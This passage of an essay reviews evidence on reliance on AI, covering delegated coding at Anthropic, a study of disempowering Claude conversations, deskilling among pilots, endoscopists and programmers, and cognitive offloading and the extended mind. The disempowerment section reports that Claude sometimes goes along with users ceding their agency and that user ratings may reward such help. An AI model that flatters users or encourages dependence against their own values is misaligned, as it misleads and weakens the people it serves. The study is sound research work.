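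The share of lines written by people doesn't show how much code they still write, because the total has grown. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so an engineer who wrote only a fifth of it by hand would still be writing more than the typical engineer merged in 2024. Some people have stopped, though. One employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

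Anthropic is also an extreme case. Fortune (2026) reported much lower shares of AI-written code elsewhere, including about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025 and, according to a study in *Science*, 29% of new Python functions from American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Those figures are older than Anthropic's, and the shares have probably risen since. Anthropic says that the share of GitHub projects with signs of AI coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

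People who delegate much of their code-writing may still keep much of the control. Most of the Anthropic staff in the company's internal research said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, and that the rest needed supervision. They kept the tasks they enjoyed and handed over work that was boring or easy to check. Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year ago. The company takes this as a sign that the code is better, which is likely, but staff would also make fewer corrections if they had stopped looking closely.

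Outside researchers have found a similar mixture of delegation and control. Anthropic (2026) let three research groups each study about 250,000 conversations with Claude through a tool that hides the conversations themselves. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that more than half involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. But in nearly three-quarters of conversations the person set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude produced. Claude sorted the conversations into categories, and nobody could check its decisions against the originals.

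The people who delegate most do not seem to feel they are losing anything. In a survey by Anthropic (2026), those who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take over more of their tasks within a year. They were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and sense of meaning at work. Their optimism may be justified, or optimists may be quicker to delegate.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

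Sharma and colleagues, half of whom work at Anthropic, searched 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones in which relying on Claude might work against the user. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a more capable Claude model rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe".

Disempowerment can be defined more narrowly than as a loss of influence over society. In this sense, people are disempowered in a given situation to the extent that they believe false things about it, make value judgments that are not true to their own values, or act against those values. A loss of skill counts only if it leads to one of these, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

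Transcripts rarely reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user's regret at sending a message Claude had drafted.

| What Claude might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
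| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes conversations with moderate or severe potential. Mild potential was far more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Severe dependence, in which users said, for example, that they could not get through the day without Claude, appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, severe potential for false beliefs alone would appear in about 76,000 of them.

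Users mostly asked for this help themselves. Some asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and came back for the next one. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the problem arises from people "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude goes along with it. This is close to what Kaczynski described, but in private life rather than in the running of society.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential also got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but not when they had come to believe something false. People cannot regret a false belief until they discover that it is false. Training models on such ratings may reward help that users would later wish they had refused.

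Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The trend is at best suggestive evidence of drift, because the study did not follow users from one conversation to the next.

The ratings are also rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the two could still disagree often. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

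The potential for harm was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8% including moderate cases. It was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. By the study's definition, a programmer who hands over all her coding and gets the program she wanted has lost nothing, even if she could no longer write it herself.

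## Deskilling: losing abilities that machines take over

A programmer who relies on a machine to write software and can no longer write it herself has lost a skill, even if she is happy with the software. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) made "deskilling" the common word for such losses. Braverman, an American socialist and former coppersmith, argued that managers deliberately take the skill out of work. A worker who alone knows how to do a job can control its pace and demand good pay, so managers have a reason to make that knowledge unnecessary.

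Braverman found the method in the writings of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management" around 1900. Managers study how skilled workers do a job and write down what they learn. They move the planning into an office, so that workers only carry out instructions, and then use their monopoly on the knowledge to dictate each step and its timing. This also saves money on wages because, as Charles Babbage had pointed out in 1832, an employer who divides a craft into parts needs to pay the skilled rate only for the parts that require skill.

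Machines can further separate planning from manual work. A machinist used to read a drawing, plan the cuts and guide the tool. Numerically controlled machine tools, which follow coded instructions on tape, let firms give the planning to a programmer in an office and hire a lower-paid worker to load the metal. Braverman stressed that the technology did not require this. Machinists could have learned to prepare the tapes, but firms mostly preferred to divide the work.

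Later sociologists objected that managers' plans often failed, because workers resisted them and firms found that they still needed workers' judgment. Braverman's account also fits poorly where nobody is trying to take the skill away. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft her letters stops writing them by choice, because the drafts are good and she has other things to do. Her case calls for a different remedy, since a union could demand that machinists write the tapes but would have trouble stopping its members from using a tool they like. The two cases can overlap, as when an employer sets a quota that only people who use the machine can meet. Writers now apply the term "deskilling" well beyond factories, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor has extended it to moral judgment.

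### Bainbridge's ironies

In her short 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, showed how automation can weaken skills that everyone involved wants to keep. The paper dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft.

Her argument starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and wants to replace them. The designer automates whatever he can specify in advance. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

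People are poor at monitoring machines. Research on vigilance has shown that even a motivated person cannot attend for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. The designer can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. And if the firm installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly equipped to judge whether a given decision is right.

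Taking over from the machine is harder still. A practised operator makes a few well-judged adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects too far and makes the process oscillate. Operators are also slow to recall knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a plant behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need to know its current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants would come in a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm has no such time. Because something has already gone wrong, he needs more skill than usual, but lack of practice has left him with less.

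Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human to step in, may need the most spending on training its operators. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A simulator can teach general strategies, but it cannot prepare operators for a fault nobody has foreseen.

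People most often cite Air France Flight 447 in support of Bainbridge. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. One of the two co-pilots at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that neither man had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Because the pilots had never properly learned this skill, the case supports Bainbridge's point about rare emergencies better than it supports the claim that skills decay.

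Her argument also assumes that a person has to deal with the failures. Lifts once had attendants who stopped the car level with each floor by hand, and nobody worries that passengers today could not do it. When a lift fails, it stops and the passengers wait for a mechanic, but an airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so its pilots have to deal with the failure themselves.

### Pilots flying by hand

Airline pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's argument, because they all learned to fly by hand and then spent years mostly supervising an autopilot. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' skills at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft were mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble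 with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, without the usual guidance. Pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. Long-haul captains, who may have thousands of flying hours but make few landings, did comparatively badly.

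Neither study followed the same pilots over time. Casner's group was small and had no earlier scores for comparison. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared groups that differed in other ways too, since long-haul captains tend to be older and fly different aircraft. The two results are compatible if pilots keep enough manual skill for ordinary flying but lose precision. Without waiting for better evidence, the American aviation authority asked airlines in 2013 to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow.

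### Losing a skill, never learning it, and replacing it

Bainbridge observed that most of the people who supervised automated plants in her day had previously run them by hand, and that designers were relying on skills the next generation would not have. The term "deskilling" often covers both losing a skill and never learning it, which are separate in her account.

People who lose a skill usually relearn it faster than beginners learn it, and they may notice that they have become slower or clumsier. People who never learned the skill have neither advantage. They may not know what a competent person would have spotted, and an employer who compares their work with last year's will see no decline. They also may not have chosen to go without the skill. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites research on surgical robots, which let an expert at the console operate with less help. Trainees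 took less part in operations, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working for them, although some found other ways to learn.

A person can also replace an old skill with a new one. Photographers who stopped developing film learned to edit images on a screen, which did the same job. The new skill only partly replaces the old one when the old one is still needed. A programmer who becomes good at instructing an AI system has learned something useful, but she still needs her old programming skills if she has to find the system's errors.

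Researchers can detect lost skills with before-and-after studies of experienced workers, but they can detect skills that people never acquired only by comparing learners. This is one reason the medical and programming research look so different.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling is a drop in endoscopists' detection rate after they had worked with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, according to *The Hospitalist*, colonoscopies were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The researchers analysed only those done without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three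 months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%).

That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The design leaves room for other explanations. AI was randomly assigned after its introduction, but the study compares two periods, and no group worked without AI throughout. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation, changes in the kind of patient and other trends over time as possible causes. Two of the study's results strengthen that worry. Detection with AI was not significantly higher than it had been before AI arrived, although AI had raised detection in many trials. This would make sense if something else had lowered the rate for everyone. The fall was also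 steeper in centres that had started with higher rates. Centres with unusually high rates over three months tend to have more ordinary rates in the next three, with or without AI.

A larger and longer study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and the researchers counted how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

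The seven less experienced endoscopists found one in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% afterwards. For the six experienced ones, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six of the 13 endoscopists got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which is roughly what one would expect if AI had no lasting effect.

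Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect may fade once people give up the aid. If so, the Polish endoscopists lost something closer to a habit of attention than a skill. Other research has found that endoscopists' eyes travel a shorter distance when the aid is on, which might be because they have begun to wait for the marker. Such a lapse would be temporary rather than a permanent loss of ability, but it would still endanger patients examined without AI.

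The Norwegian result also has weaknesses. The experienced endoscopists gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may have paid it little attention. If so, they had no reason to lose skill because of it. The less experienced ones were still learning, and ordinary improvement over the average of 17 months between their first and last phases could have hidden a loss. Three of them did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced group, the data are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, a range that overlaps with the Polish one.

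A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection after endoscopists began using AI, and those with the highest detection rates kept improving. This study also cannot separate the effect of AI from ordinary learning. The evidence so far justifies concern about what endoscopists miss on days without AI, but not the claim that AI has made them permanently worse.

### Programmers learning something new

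In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well people learn a new skill. They randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave each person up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. One group could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, while the other had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

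The group with the assistant averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper reports 17%). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors while working, compared with one for those with AI, and probably learned from fixing them. The assistant did not make people significantly faster overall, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it.

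The average hides large differences between people who used the assistant in different ways.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the writing to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
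| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Those who delegated everything finished about three and a half minutes sooner than the group without AI, but learned little. However, the groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar split among people doing fractions with a chatbot, which may have the same explanation.

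The trial also lasted only about an hour. The programmers received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, and had no job that depended on knowing Trio. Nobody tested them again a month later. The result shows that people can finish a task with AI without learning much from it, but not whether they would catch up over a year of real work. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with newer coding agents, which require less human involvement than the chat assistant they used. Tamkin works for Anthropic and Shen did the research on one of its fellowships, so the finding does not favor their sponsor.

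In an earlier pilot of the trial, about 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after Shen and Tamkin made the ban more explicit. They had to switch to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens.

### Longer studies of learners

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he inferred it from a pattern of solving more problems at the first attempt, with fewer tries and fewer quick corrections. Ordinary users who showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved more slowly, gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain, for each standard deviation difference in the pattern. Users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no clear slowdown. Among users who started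 in the AI era and reached the main university contest, those who had moved further towards the pattern belonged to teams that did somewhat better there, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Yao's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice and others use it to practise better, and that the qualifying rounds keep out the first group. This is plausible, but the pattern is an uncertain sign of AI use, since a programmer who was simply improving would also solve more problems at the first try. Even taken at face value, a 6% slowdown is much milder than one would expect from Shen and Tamkin's quiz scores.

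Patent lawyers did even better. David Autor and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of 133 lawyers at 11 American firms access to AI for three months, according to the newsletter The Signal. When all the lawyers later worked without AI, those who had used it did better by 0.32 standard deviations, about enough to lift an average lawyer above 63% of the others. The lasting gain came from the senior lawyers. Juniors showed no gain on average, but more of them did either well or badly than in the control group. Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, states that the lawyers with AI also got training in how to apply it, so the training may explain part of the gain.

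Customer-support agents also seem to have learned from their AI assistant. *the apprenticeship cliff* describes a study of 5,172 agents in which those who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement during outages. The assistant had suggested replies that drew on earlier conversations, so novices saw many examples of good answers.

These results count against a simple version of the premise that unused abilities weaken, because people who work with a machine do not always stop using the ability. The senior lawyers still had to judge each draft, and could compare it with what they would have written. A junior lawyer who has never written a good patent claim has less to compare the draft with, and may study it or just send it off.

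### Narrow and broad deskilling

Ibrahim and colleagues call the loss of a single skill narrow deskilling and give mental arithmetic as the example. This is easier to accept than losing many skills, because calculators are very reliable, arithmetic is self-contained, and mistakes usually do little harm. The researchers fear that chatbots will instead cause broad deskilling, in which reasoning, writing, judgment and the handling of emotions weaken together. They consider this worse because people cannot rely on chatbots in all these areas as safely as they rely on calculators for arithmetic, and because other abilities depend on these ones. Someone who reasons less well, for example, will also be worse at evaluating what the chatbot tells them.

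The distinction is useful, but a self-contained skill can still be dangerous to lose. Landing an aircraft by hand is about as self-contained as mental arithmetic, and losing that skill could kill hundreds of people. A narrow loss is therefore safe only if the machine is reliable or its mistakes do little harm. As chatbots make fewer mistakes, the first of the two reasons weakens, although Bainbridge would add that people then get less practice at catching the mistakes that remain. Even arithmetic is less self-contained than it looks, since a shopper with no feel for numbers may not notice a bill that is ten times too high.

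It is also uncertain whether losing one ability weakens others. Daniel Simons and colleagues (2016), in *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?*, found good evidence that people improve at the tasks they train on, but little evidence that they improve at distantly related ones or at everyday thinking. If the benefits of practice are this narrow, the harm from losing practice may be too. A manager who stops writing her own reports might become a poor writer but remain a good judge of people.

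Broad deskilling could still happen more simply, if people use one machine for many kinds of task. A calculator replaces practice only at arithmetic, while a chatbot can replace practice at writing, planning, calculating and arguing. Each ability would then decline from its own lack of practice, not because another had declined. The danger would depend on how much of a person's daily activity relies on the machine, and someone who used it for one kind of task would have little risk of losing other abilities.

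The occupational studies cannot settle whether dependence on machines causes a general human decline, because each measures performance at a single job. AI researchers have given deskilling little attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found none on the subject.

### Skills that were worth dropping

Many people are not worried by deskilling, because societies have always lost skills and are mostly better off. Few adults today can thatch a roof, use a slide rule or run a telephone switchboard. Machines do these jobs or have made them unnecessary, and people have used the time to learn other things. On this view, someone who mourns each lost skill is ignoring what people have gained.

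There is good evidence for part of this. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found that the effect of automation on an occupation depends on which tasks machines take over. Wages rose and employment fell where automation removed the tasks that needed little expertise, and the reverse happened where it removed the expert tasks. A spelling checker leaves a proofreader with the harder part of her work, so fewer people can do what remains and it pays better. Satellite navigation takes over the part of a taxi driver's job that took longest to learn, so more people can drive a taxi, for less money. Braverman's account fits the existing drivers, but he said less about how newcomers benefit when they can now get the work.

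People also gain new skills. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, reports a survey that asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI lets them do that they could not do before. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, 37% work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% new kinds of work, mostly building and directing AI agents. Developers also said that AI had helped them learn new skills. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI tools, and the question invited positive answers. Choudhuri adds that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers still have to judge it. At least some of the new work therefore depends on skills that developers already had.

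The evidence from chess is firmer. According to research that Yao summarises, training with computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mainly among weaker players. The computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to find their own moves.

The reply works best for skills like thatching or operating a switchboard. Nobody needs them as a backup or to check the machine, and nothing else that people want to learn depends on them. It does not cover pilots, who have to fly when the autopilot cannot. Skills that seem obsolete may also still be needed as a backup. In 2015 the United States Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, which it had dropped about a decade earlier, because an enemy might disable GPS.

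The reply also does not cover people who still have to check a machine's work, such as programmers who review AI-written code, and it does not adequately address learners. If junior lawyers need to draft claims badly for some years before they can judge a good one, a firm that automates the drafting will save money now but will later be short of senior lawyers, and eventually of people to teach the juniors.

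A society can also be right to drop a skill whose loss seriously harms the people who had it. A machinist who spent ten years learning his trade does not recover those years when his grandchildren find better jobs. Compensation or retraining can help him, and his loss does not justify keeping the old lathe in use.

The reply is least convincing for abilities that people use in almost everything they do. Someone deciding whether a skill is worth keeping has to remember relevant facts, weigh reasons and notice bad arguments. If those abilities weakened, new occupations would not make up for the loss, because people would need the same abilities to learn a new occupation.

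## Cognitive offloading: what happens to memory and reasoning

The fear that a tool will weaken memory and reasoning is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, in which the tool is writing. Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invented writing and recommends it to King Thamus as "an elixir of memory and wisdom" (Perseus Digital Library translation). Thamus replies that an inventor is too fond of his invention to judge how it will affect its users. He predicts that people who trust writing will stop practising their memory, and calls it an elixir "not of memory, but of reminding". He also predicts that pupils will read a great deal without instruction and will seem wise while remaining mostly ignorant.

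People who think such fears are overblown often cite this story, because writing turned out so well. The warning itself is known only because Plato wrote it down. But Thamus may have been right about memory. Singers in some cultures without writing could perform epics thousands of lines long, and few literate people can do anything similar. He did not mention how much people would gain from writing, which lets them work with long proofs and a year's accounts that almost nobody could hold in their head.

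Socrates' story that writing weakens memory fits the premise that unused abilities weaken. It also suggests that losing an ability can be worthwhile for what is gained, though it doesn't show that the next loss will be. The story is weak evidence even that memory declined, because nobody measured Greek memories before and after writing spread, and Phaedrus accuses Socrates of making the story up.

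Socrates also complains that a written text, like a painting, cannot answer questions, and that a reader who questions it only gets the same words again. He concludes that writing can remind people of what they already know but cannot teach them anything. He does not object to people writing reminders for their old age. A chatbot does answer questions, so it avoids this complaint and may be a better teacher than a scroll. But it also makes seeming wise easier, since a student who borrows ideas from a book at least has to find and read them.

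### Why people offload, and what they forget

The psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert brought together the scattered modern research in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), asking what leads people to offload mental work and how doing so affects their thinking. They argue that people decide whether to offload by comparing how well they think they would do alone with how well they think they would do with help. According to Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, people who misjudge their own abilities may offload when they shouldn't, or fail to when they should.

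*Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* describes experiments in which people offloaded more when a tool responded without delay and took fewer steps to use. Few tools respond faster than a chatbot or take fewer steps to use.

Besides preventing memory errors, offloading can free people to think about something harder. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* gives the example of an AI system that outlines a dense article, leaving the reader more capacity to compare its claims and check its assumptions. But the paper warns that reducing effort is not the same as learning. A reader who doesn't have to outline the article may spend the time on its argument, or may read no further than the outline.

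The "Google effect" is the best-known claim about how offloading affects memory. Betsy Sparrow and colleagues introduced it in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), a set of four experiments. In one, people who had just faced hard trivia questions were slower to name the colour of computer-related words, as if the questions had made them think of searching. In another, people typed trivia into a computer and later remembered less of it if they believed the computer had saved it.

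The colour-naming result was one of eight that failed to replicate when Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated one experiment from each of 21 social-science papers in *Nature* and *Science*. The effect of saving has held up better, with a condition that Schooler and Storm (2021) state in their title, *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information, if the saving process is perceived as reliable*. Technology Networks' *Using the outside world to save on brainpower* mentions a similar result from a museum study, in which visitors remembered less about objects they had photographed.

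These findings show that people put less effort into memorising what they expect to find again, as they would with a shopping list, but not that the internet has damaged anyone's memory. Thamus also predicted that people would think themselves wiser than they are. The University of Cambridge's *Cognitive Offloading*, which summarises Risko and Gilbert's review, describes mixed evidence on whether internet access makes people overrate their own knowledge.

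### Whether the tool is part of the mind

All these experiments measure what a person can do without the tool. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that separating the person from the tool in this way can be a mistake. Their first example is the computer game *Tetris*, in which players fit falling blocks into gaps. Rotating a block mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing the button that rotates it on the screen takes about 300. Players press the button partly to find out whether the block will fit. If a chip in the brain did the same job, most people would call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason not to call it that when it happens on a screen.

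Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs, which the philosopher Brie Gertler calls the more contentious part. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

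An obvious objection is that Otto could lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga can lose access to her memory when she is drunk or asleep, yet nobody concludes that her memory is not part of her mind. Their standard is that the information is usually there when the person needs it.

If "The Extended Mind" is right that a notebook can be part of a person's memory, Otto's poor score without his notebook does not show that he has declined. The same holds for anyone who relies on a dependable tool and is tested without it. This argument applies Butler's view of machines as limbs to the mind.

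However, the thesis does little to answer worries about dependence. Clark and Chalmers themselves say that taking away the external part lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. Describing Otto's notebook as part of his mind doesn't make him any less helpless without it, and it makes losing the notebook sound worse.

Clark and Chalmers also set conditions for counting the notebook's contents as Otto's beliefs. Otto uses the notebook constantly, can consult it easily, and automatically accepts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, although they are unsure whether a belief requires this. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably not meet these conditions except for people who were unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting. Many people now fit that description, but their tools differ from a notebook in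 important ways.

#### Tools that belong to someone else

Otto owns his notebook, but a chatbot belongs to a company that can withdraw it. Clark and Chalmers remark that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. On that view, taking a chatbot away from someone who thinks with it would be more like injuring them than cancelling a subscription. That might be an argument for giving users legal rights over such tools. While users lack those rights, it is also a reason for them to stay able to do some things without the tools.

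#### Tools that change without notice

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a false entry somebody had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*. In their first experiment, 72 students heard lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed them into a computer file. The students counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds with the screen off, then wrote down the words with the file in front of them. On the fourth and last list, a researcher secretly added a word to the file while the students were counting.

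Every student wrote down the added word. When it was in the middle of the list, they were on average 79% confident that they had heard it, compared with 89% for the words they really had heard. When it was at the top, average confidence fell to 46%. People tend to remember the start of a list best, so those students may have remembered just enough on their own to be suspicious. In later experiments in the same paper, people often falsely remembered the added word even without the file.

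These students had no reason to distrust the file and nothing to lose by copying it. Someone whose bank details had changed would probably be more careful. Even so, the result raises a difficulty for the idea of the extended mind. To notice that an external memory has changed, people need some memory of what it used to contain, and offloading leaves them without one. The problem is worse for chatbot users, because an answer can change when a company updates its model, even if nobody has tampered with it.

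#### Tools that supply the judgment

Otto's notebook contains what he has already decided to believe, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to accept a job gets a conclusion they never reached themselves. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) are sympathetic to the extended mind but see this as a new kind of challenge. Earlier tools supported single functions such as memory or calculation, while generative AI also weighs the evidence, compares the options and recommends one. They think delegation is safe only if it is structured, for example by requiring the system to give reasons, signal its uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

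The extended mind thesis is hard to apply to chatbots. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he accepts its contents automatically. A person who checks everything a chatbot tells her does not meet that condition, so for her it is an outside source, like a newspaper. A person who believes whatever it tells him comes much closer. Under the thesis, the users critics worry about most would therefore have the best excuse for their reliance. Defenders of the thesis could require that the person consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, but then most of what a chatbot supplies would not be part of the user's mind.

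The thesis is most convincing for tools like the notebook, which users control and use to store conclusions they have reached. For most AI systems, it still matters what people can do without them.

### What people can do after the AI is gone

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The other group worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups faced three more problems unaided. Pay did not depend on the answers, and participants could skip any problem. The third experiment used the same design with reading comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT,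 the American college entrance exam.

| Unaided test | Fractions, experiment 1 | Fractions, experiment 2 | Reading, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The large gap in experiment 1 is unreliable because of how Liu and colleagues excluded people. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove those who could not do fractions. But people with the assistant could solve enough problems by copying its answers. Liu and colleagues excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the AI group kept the kind of weak participants that the control group lost.

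If everyone who was dropped would have solved none of the test problems, including them would lower the control group's success rate from roughly 74% to 54% and the AI group's from 57% to 55%, eliminating the gap. That is a worst case, since some of those people may have failed only the attention check. But experiment 1 alone cannot show that the AI did any harm.

Liu and colleagues designed experiment 2 to fix this problem. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people based on the results, removing about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples and took it away before the test, so that both groups lost something. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. This was still statistically significant (*p* = 0.019) but small, equivalent to about one person in six getting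 one more problem wrong. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.24).

When Liu and colleagues kept only the people who had solved all three easy problems, the gap was 7 points, although the group sizes they give for this check do not quite add up. In the reading experiment, both differences were significant and remained so after they dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size.

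Skipped problems counted as wrong, so part of the gap in solving comes from people who gave up. In each experiment, the difference in skipping is about half the difference in solving. Some of those who skipped might have solved the problem if they had tried, so the AI may have reduced their willingness to work as much as their ability. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder and the next request for help more tempting. They add that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. Some participants may also just have been annoyed at losing the assistant, and they had no financial reason to carry on.

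### Asking for answers and asking for hints

In experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. On these figures, the harm was concentrated among those who mostly asked for answers.

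That comparison is not causal, because people chose how to use the assistant. All the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start, but three easy problems are a poor measure of how people cope with hard ones, or of how much they care. The remaining 12% of the AI group said they had not used the assistant, and they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Since the assistant can hardly have helped people who did not use it, they were most likely more able or more determined to begin with. Those who asked for answers may have been less so.

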